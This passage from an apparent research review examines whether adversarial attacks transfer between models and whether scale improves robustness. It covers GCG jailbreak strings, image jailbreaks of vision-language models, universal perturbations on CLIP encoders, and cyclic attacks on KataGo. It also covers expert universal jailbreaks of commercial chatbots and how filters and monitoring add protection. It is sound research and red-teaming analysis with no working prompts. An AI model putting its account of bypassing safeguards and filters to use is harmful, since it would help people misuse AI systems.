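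This explanation gives little reason to expect that size alone will remove the weakness. Non-robust features improve accuracy on unaltered pictures, so ordinary training favours them in large networks as much as in small ones. Adversarial training removes this advantage by penalising features that an attacker can reverse.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these features are shortcuts, useful only for one kind of training. They found the same features of little use in models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. If they are right, attacks should transfer less well between models with different training goals, and several of the results below fit that prediction.

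### Slightly robust surrogates

Targeted attacks used to transfer poorly. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) greatly improved their transfer by changing only the surrogate model. They used ResNet-50 surrogates adversarially trained at different ℓ2 budgets. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, with a random target class for each image and an attack budget of 16/255.

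The table shows how often each target network chose the attacker's class, in percent. The columns give the ℓ2 budget used to train the surrogate, with 0 meaning ordinary training.

| Target | Surrogate, 0 | Surrogate, 0.1 | Surrogate, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
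| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Vision transformer | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

An ℓ2 training budget of 0.1 is tiny, since changing every value in an image of this size by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 24. Training with this budget gives the surrogate almost no protection, but attacks built on the surrogate transfer far better. Transfer improves most to the transformer and CLIP, which differ most from the surrogate.

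Beyond some point, making the surrogate more robust makes its attacks transfer less well. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use. Attacks on it therefore don't change those features, so they affect ordinary targets less.

They checked this by comparing the networks' internal representations, the lists of numbers in the layer just before the output. They altered one picture until the surrogate's representation of it nearly matched that of a second picture, then measured how similar the target's representations of the two were. With the vision transformer as target, the average cosine similarity was 0.07 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.21 for one trained at a budget of 0.5 and 0.09 for one trained at 5.

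The low value for ordinary surrogates complicates Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. Ordinary networks may share only a few vulnerable features, enough for some attacks to transfer but too few to change the whole representation. A slightly robust network seems to learn features that overlap with those of every network tested.

#### Robust targets

In the same study, adversarially trained targets resisted attacks from ordinary surrogates well. Targeted attacks failed to transfer even though they exceeded the ℓ2 budget of 3 used to train the targets. But success against these targets rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust, so a developer who tests a robust model only with attacks from ordinary surrogates will underestimate the risk.

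Later results are mostly similar. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks transferred significantly better from adversarially trained surrogates than from ordinary ones. The targets included adversarially trained networks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tested targeted attacks from surrogates with an even smaller training budget of 0.01. Against Swin, a kind of vision transformer, the success rate was 13.1% from a ResNet-18 and 23.2% from a ResNet-50. An improved attack, which aims for the target class in many parts of the picture at once, raised these rates to 25.7% and 41.6%.

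The kind of robustness a surrogate has also matters, because training that only smooths its behaviour on unaltered pictures can make its attacks transfer less often. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that untargeted attacks from an ordinary surrogate fooled a VGG-16 on 61.7% of pictures at the largest perturbation limit tested. The rate fell to 43.9% when the surrogate was trained on blends of two pictures, and to 29.3% with a stronger version of that training.

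*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no benefit from choosing a more robust surrogate. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, divided them into ten groups and measured how well attacks built on them transferred. The correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten groups, correlations of this size could hide a moderate effect. The finding does not contradict Springer and colleagues, who found that slightly robust surrogates improve transfer compared with non-robust ones, but that the benefit disappears at high robustness.

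Large attack budgets can exaggerate transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested an ordinary PGD attack with an adversarially trained Swin-B as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The attack succeeded on at least 68% of images against each of four targets. But this budget is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and a change that large can badly damage an image regardless of the surrogate. The study therefore added stricter tests, including one at 4/255.

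#### Releasing robust models

Publishing a robust model as a defence also gives attackers a better surrogate. Springer and colleagues used surrogates that other researchers had already released, and they acknowledge that attackers could use their method against existing systems.

Withholding a new, highly robust model would do little to protect ordinary models, because the most useful surrogates for attacking them are only slightly robust and already public. Releasing it poses a greater risk to other robust models, especially if many products use the same robust encoder, since an attacker who has the encoder's weights can prepare one attack for all of them. Before releasing their own models, developers can reduce this risk by testing them against attacks built on the best public robust models.

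### Attack strings for language models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues introduced GCG and claimed that the strings it finds are universal and transferable. They built strings using open models, mainly Vicuna, and reported that the same strings jailbroke commercial chatbots, including versions of GPT and Claude.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters to test whether attacks transfer. They took three groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had worked well for Zou and colleagues, and built three adversarial strings on each group. They measured a string's effect by subtracting the share of harmful answers without it from the share with it.

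The strings transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B, but their average effect was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling-7B. These three were trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate example answers were easier to attack, although one of them, OpenChat 3.5, was also resistant.

Strings built directly on the preference-optimised models did not transfer consistently either. Strings built on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. These failures are weak evidence about how size affects transfer, because the attack hardly worked even on the surrogates themselves. The strings built on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

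The results show that a model can refuse harmful requests and still be vulnerable to attacks. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers that included those of the chat version. The new model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five safety tests. Yet models trained by imitation were, as a group, highly vulnerable to attack strings. For most of these models, a string that worked on the requests used to build it also worked on new kinds of request. Strings therefore generalized across requests much more reliably than they transferred between models.

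Meade and colleagues do not dispute the original measurements. They reproduced some of them, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have patched in the meantime. They claim that GCG does not reliably find transferable strings for preference-optimised models, not that none exist. A better search might find some, and all of these models are now old.

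### Image jailbreaks for vision-language models

Since attacks transfer between image classifiers and sometimes between language models, one would expect them to transfer between models that combine the two. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would make such a model comply with many different harmful requests. They used more than 40 open models that combined various image encoders and language models.

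Every attack image worked on the model it was built for, but almost none worked on any other model. Transfer was no more likely when the two models had the same image encoder or the same language model. An image built on eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps to find as an image for one model, but it did not transfer any better to other models.

The researchers then tried targets that were nearly identical to the surrogate. A judge model scored how harmful and helpful each answer was.

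- Extra training data: three targets had the same starting weights as the surrogate and the same training data plus some more. Their scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the surrogate.
- Longer training: the target was the surrogate itself after two more passes through its training data. It scored about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored without an attack.
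- A different order of training: the target had a separate first stage in which only the part connecting the image encoder to the language model learned. The attack did not transfer at all.

Attacks transferred strongly when the researchers built an image using eight models very similar to the target, though the model with the separate first stage still resisted them. An attacker would rarely have eight models that similar to a secret commercial one, but the result could matter for a company that publishes many versions of one model.

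### Input space and representation space

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain these failures. They argue that attacks on the input can transfer because all models receive the same kind of input, but attacks on a model's internal representation usually cannot, because each model arranges its representation differently.

For example, suppose two networks each compute the same two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, from a picture, and both use *a* as their score. One stores them in the order (*a*, *b*) and the other in the order (*b*, *a*). Any change to the picture changes both scores by the same amount. But adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first network's score by 1 and leaves the second network's score unchanged.

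Gupta and colleagues prove a more general version for two networks that compute exactly the same function, with representations of H numbers that differ by a random rotation. An attack on the input transfers perfectly. The best attack on the first network's representation is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and the average size of its effect, as a share of the effect on the first network, is about

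√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%. Real networks do not compute identical functions or differ by random rotations, so the theorem illustrates the idea but does not show that it holds in practice. The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of model.

#### Image classifiers

One experiment used ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. Between one and seven of them served as surrogates for building universal perturbations meant to push pictures from one class into another. Perturbations added to the pictures worked almost as well on the other networks as on the surrogates. Those added to the output of an internal layer worked much less well on the other networks, though attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred.

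The large perturbation budgets make the comparison less convincing. They ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about 64/255, and the largest lets an attacker replace the picture completely. It would not be surprising if every network then agreed on the new class.

#### Language models

For language models, the attack on the representation was a soft prompt, a list of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. The researchers divided eight models into three groups so that a soft prompt built for one model would fit the others in its group. They attacked each model five times, and the soft prompts almost never made another model more harmful.

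They also tested the prediction that these attacks transfer when the models' representations match. They fine-tuned one Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models, often working as well as they did on the surrogate. The average cosine similarity between the models' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently trained models.

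This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the same kind of attack worked between related models and failed between unrelated ones. But fine-tuned copies of one model have much else in common, so the experiment does not prove that matching representations cause attacks to transfer. A second similarity measure, which ignores rotations, reached 0.99 for some independent models. This fits the theorem that two networks can contain the same information and still not be vulnerable to the same attacks.

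#### Vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues treat text as the true input of a vision-language model and an image as a change to its internal representation, because a separate encoder and connector convert the image before it reaches the language model. They built text attacks on pairs of surrogate vision-language models and tested them on 14 others, without any image. Unlike the image jailbreaks, some of these attacks clearly transferred. Success ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when the target had the same language model as the surrogates.

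The researchers then bypassed the image encoder and the part that connects it to the language model, and optimised the numbers that the language model receives in place of an image. These attacks did transfer between models. The connecting part therefore seems to stop image jailbreaks from transferring, since each model's version converts images differently.

Whether an image counts as a representation is debatable, since every vision-language model receives the same pixels. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an attack usually fails to transfer if it must control the language model through a connecting component that the other model doesn't share. This obstacle doesn't apply to attacks that only need to confuse the image encoder.

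### Universal perturbations for CLIP-type encoders

Universal perturbations transfer well between CLIP encoders. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built universal perturbations with a budget of 12/255 and tested them on nine encoders they had not used as surrogates. They measured success as the share of original accuracy that a perturbation removed, averaged over eight classification datasets.

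| Surrogates available | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

At each step, the attack uses only a few surrogates, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least. With 16 available, choosing them at random lowered the success rate only from 69.2% to 66.9%, so the variety of surrogates mattered more than the method of choosing them. Using one surrogate per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took about 0.3 days on a single processor instead of 8, so a strong attack using public encoders needs only modest computing time.

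The perturbations also harmed vision-language models, although Huang and colleagues never used one as a surrogate. The table shows how much the perturbation built from 64 encoders lowered scores, as a percentage of the original score.

| Target | Image encoder | Language model | Captions (COCO) | Questions (OK-VQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L | MPT, 1 billion parameters | 53.3 | 28.3 |
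| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L | Vicuna, 7 billion | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA ViT-G | Llama 2, 7 billion | 28.6 | 17.6 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA ViT-G | OPT, 6.7 billion | 64.1 | 53.7 |

These results are compatible with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported. Spoiling a caption only requires making the encoder misrepresent the picture, which is much easier than making a model obey harmful requests. Huang and colleagues also built targeted perturbations that pushed answers towards a chosen description, so transferred attacks can do more than cause random errors.

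Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP gave uneven protection. Against fine-tuned encoders, universal patches and ℓ2 perturbations worked better than ℓ∞ ones.

#### Success by surrogate and target

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) gives results for each pair of models. The attack adds one universal perturbation to every picture, again at 12/255, and replaces one word in every caption. The task is to find the right caption for a picture. The models in the table are CLIP encoders, except for ALBEF and TCL, which also match pictures with text but have different training goals from CLIP. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

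| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6 | 77.4 | – | 55.0 | 61.8 | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | – | 79.8 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 34.1 |
| ALBEF | 60.3 | 52.9 | 41.0 | 46.3 | 41.1 | – | 65.1 |
| TCL | 63.2 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 47.4 | 42.6 | 64.1 | – |

Attacks transferred best between models with similar training goals, as one would expect from Li and colleagues' objection. Success also depended on the direction of transfer. Attacks made on ViT-B/16 succeeded against ResNet-50 76.6% of the time, but attacks made on ResNet-50 succeeded against ViT-B/16 only 37.7% of the time. Huang and colleagues likewise found that attacks made on convolutional surrogates worked poorly against transformers.

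The changed word accounts for much of this success. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the image perturbation alone succeeded on 67.4% of examples against ResNet-50, but on only 28.3% against ViT-B/32, 20.3% against ALBEF and 24.3% against TCL. Against the last three models, changing one word alone worked better than perturbing the image alone.

### Whether larger targets are safer

The closest comparison of target sizes in that table is between CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. OpenAI trained both on the same data, and they divide pictures into patches of similar size, but ViT-L/14's image encoder has more than three times as many parameters. Attacks made using ALBEF and TCL as surrogates succeeded almost equally often against both targets, while those made using ResNet-50 succeeded slightly less often against the larger one. An older attack in the same comparison, which changes only the picture,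 succeeded slightly more often against the larger encoder with all three surrogates. These results show no sign that size gives useful protection, but two targets are too few to establish a trend.

Other comparisons involve models that differ in much more than size. Springer and colleagues found NASNetLarge easier to fool than MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, but the two have very different designs. Huang and colleagues report that their method often selected very large encoders because they were hard to fool, but those encoders had also been trained on very large datasets. Among their vision-language models, LLaVA lost less of its caption score than OpenFlamingo, which has the same image encoder and a smaller language model. The difference in losses was even larger between BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, although their language models are almost the same size.

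Theory also leaves open whether attacks transfer more or less easily between larger models. Larger models usually have longer internal representations, and the theorem of Gupta and colleagues implies that attacks on longer representations are less likely to transfer. But they also cite evidence that representations become more alike as models grow, which would make transfer more likely. They leave the effect of size to future work.

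A proper test of how model size affects transfer would need targets that differ only in size, with the same design, data and training method, and several random starts at each size. Models of every size should also serve as surrogates, alongside models from unrelated families. Otherwise, a large target might look safe only because the surrogate was small and so less like it. The attacks would have to work well on their own surrogates, and the test should use only inputs that every target handles correctly when not attacked. It would also need several attack budgets to keep the success rates away from 0 and 100%.

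Testing attacks between every pair of model sizes, with and without adversarial training, would show whether scale or adversarial training reduces transfer and whether combining them reduces it more than either does alone. Most of the models needed for this test already exist. The Pythia language models were trained on the same text at many sizes, and Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained wide residual networks of eight sizes with one method.

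## Evidence from deployed systems and superhuman Go programs

The best Go programs play far better than any person, but they still lose to simple strategies that fail against human amateurs. This makes Go a good test of whether vulnerability to attack disappears as systems improve. Image classifiers and chatbots are harder to interpret because they still make mistakes that people would not make, so their vulnerability might come from limited skill. The defences tried so far in Go have made the attacks harder without stopping them. Commercial language models also remain vulnerable, although getting past the safeguards on some systems now takes experts hours.

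### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

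Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. They had grey-box access, which let them run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights or compute gradients. The attacker could make only legal moves. It learned as follows:

1. Play games against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When searching ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
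3. Learn only from the attacker's moves, so that it does not simply copy KataGo.
4. After winning often enough, move on to a stronger version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that prevented this mistake, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it exploited a different weakness.

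In the second strategy, the cyclic attack, the attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows how the attacker did against KataGo without the hand-written rule.

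| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps against adversarial attacks, as longer reasoning helps some language models, but KataGo still loses most games to the adversary at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

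The attacker loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific blind spot. Finding that blind spot took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against programs this strong. The attacker still predicted its opponents' replies with KataGo's network, so it often expected the wrong move.

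People have transferred the attack much more successfully than the attacking program did. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the program's games and then won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost any opponent. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A person who understands the idea can adapt it to a new opponent, which the attacking program could not do without more training.

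KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of heavy use without a known failure were therefore poor evidence that KataGo was robust.

### Three defences

Go programs should be easier to defend than image classifiers or chatbots. An attacker can make only legal moves, and a stronger defence need not make ordinary play worse. Self-play also resembles adversarial training, since the program always plays an opponent that is trying to win. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

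Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one.

#### Training on positions from known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost all 50 test games against an updated version that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

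The developer continued this training and raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the version from December 2023. One attacker used a new trick, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Another used a variant of the cyclic attack. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to the training, but another cyclic attacker beat the version from May 2024.

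#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent may be too little adversarial training, and the second defence used much more. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved program. After each round, KataGo at 256 visits won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just faced in training, but its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though that attacker was a weak player.

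The researchers tested the final program against the attacker from the last round and against a new attacker that had never played the program's earlier versions.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks. KataGo's developer had suggested that the small filters in these networks might lead them to learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer. It reached the level of top human players, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman.

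#### Results

The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defended program.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
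| Nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. More search also helped the December 2023 version, against which the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

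Every defended program remained beatable, often by an attacker trained with a small fraction of the program's compute. The gift attacker used 6% as much compute as the program it beat, the new attacker in the nine-round test used less than 5%, and the last round's attacker used 26%. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, so convolutional networks cannot be the only cause of the weakness.

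Blocking an existing attack takes far less computation than finding a new one. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. This is encouraging for developers who can update a system after each attack, but it doesn't help much against a new one. The slopes in Howe and colleagues' experiments on language models were also unfavourable to the defender.

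The cyclic attacks differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, but an amateur who understands one version can easily avoid the others. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular versions without learning the general idea, much as image classifiers can resist the attacks used in training but fail against others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly to blame, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits the mistake. They suggest training against a much wider variety of opponents, which might still produce a robust program.

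These experiments show that skill far above human level does not guarantee robustness. They provide less evidence about model size, because none of them compared small and large networks with the same design and training. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid cyclic attacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

### Universal jailbreaks of commercial language models

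The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on commercial language models under more realistic conditions. The institute's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests to one model.

The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

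The effort required to bypass safeguards had increased in some cases. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, but over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. Whether this counts as success depends on the standard used, since the second system was much harder to break but both remained vulnerable.

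The comparison covers only two systems, and the time to find a jailbreak also depends on the expert's experience and luck. The seven hours were spent finding the jailbreak, and someone who obtains a finished one can use it in much less time until the developer fixes the problem.

Tests of later models also found universal jailbreaks:

- GPT-5.5: the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.
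- GPT-5.6: the security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

These times are not directly comparable with the 7 hours for biological misuse, because developers often defend some categories of request much better than others.

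FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

Both GPT-5.6 results can be right. The institute's experts may have been more skilled or had better access, and OpenAI had blocked the attacks they reported by the time it released the model. A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists and puts an upper limit on the effort needed to find one, while a failed search shows only that those testers did not find one with their methods and budget.

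In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts with fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded far more often, so the low rate for fixed attacks, even over so many attempts, was weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

### Newer models are not always more robust

The AI Security Institute found no strong evidence that more capable models resist attacks better, although it had expected that they might, even without extra safeguards. Using data from a public jailbreaking competition, it compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success rate of attacks. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates (R² = 0.097). This is a correlation across commercial systems with different safeguards,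 so differences in how much effort developers put into defence could hide an effect of capability.

Robustness can also fall from one version to the next. In the red-team study, the overall attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for the minor update Fable 5.1. For the kind of attack that needs the fewest resources, the rate rose from 0.42% for Fable 5 to 7.63% for Fable 5.1.

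The overall rise in attack success came partly from Fable 5.1 answering more often. It answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. For one of the more elaborate attacks, the success rate rose from 5.02% on Fable 5 to 8.75% on Fable 5.1. After correcting for the difference in refusals, the rates were 9.7% and 12.1%, a much smaller relative gap. The difference in refusals did not explain the rise for the attack that needed the fewest resources, so Fable 5.1 was easier to fool with that attack. A minor update is unlikely to change model size much, so changes in training or safeguards are more plausible causes.

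More recent results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.51 and 1 − (1 − 0.057)^12 ≈ 0.51

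Real attempts are not independent, because some requests and methods are much more likely to work than others. The calculation also assumes that the developer lets the attacker keep trying.

### What filters and monitoring contribute

The language model is only one part of a commercial chatbot. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, but they may also run separate models that check the user's messages and the answers. They can ban accounts that repeatedly send suspicious requests. They can also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, so that developers can fix them quickly.

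Suppose a model complies with 20% of jailbreak attempts, and a filter then blocks 95% of the harmful answers. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 1% of attempts succeed. An outside tester would see a twentyfold improvement even though the model had not changed. A skilled attacker would look for inputs that defeat both layers, so the improvement against such an attacker would probably be smaller.

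The AI Security Institute credits better safety training, additional real-time monitoring and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks for the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but it does not say how much each contributed. The increase therefore does not show that the newer model was more robust, or that its size made any difference.

Comparisons within a single model give better evidence. The institute found that the same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other requests. Model size can't explain the difference because it is the same in both cases. The extra protection must come from safeguards aimed at biological misuse, training on such requests, or how easy the category is to recognise. Biology also has fewer harmless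 requests that resemble dangerous ones than some other areas, so a strict filter causes less inconvenience.

Users can download open-weight models and run them without filters or other outer layers, and developers cannot fix a weakness in copies already downloaded. Davies reports that these models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. This figure does not cleanly measure the models' own robustness either, because users can also change the weights to remove the tendency to refuse.

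A stronger model can make an existing filter less effective. If the model can interpret an input that the weaker monitoring model cannot, a harmful request can pass the monitor and still get an answer. The institute gives this as a reason more capable systems may sometimes be easier to attack, unless developers also improve the filters.

To separate these causes, testers would need to attack the same model with and without its filters, then repeat the test on models of several sizes with the same safety training. Developers could do this privately, but outside testers can usually test only the complete system.

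### Anthropic's release pause

Developers know more about their safeguards than outside testers do, so their decisions can also be evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

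The release pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that models Anthropic had already released stayed available. The pause therefore does not mean that Anthropic considered the filters on those models inadequate.

Anthropic evidently did not expect its new models' greater capability to make up for weaker filters. More capable models could do more harm if misused, so a filter good enough for an earlier model might not be good enough for the next. A company could therefore raise its standard even if its filters and models were no easier to attack than before.

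The pause was costly, which makes Amodei's assessment more credible than a company's usual safety assurances. But Anthropic also has reasons to publicise its caution. In the essay, Amodei argues for new safety laws and says responsible practices help the company recruit and put pressure on competitors. In the passage on the pause, he gives no attack success rates and does not say what standard the filters have to meet, so outsiders cannot tell how far short they fell.
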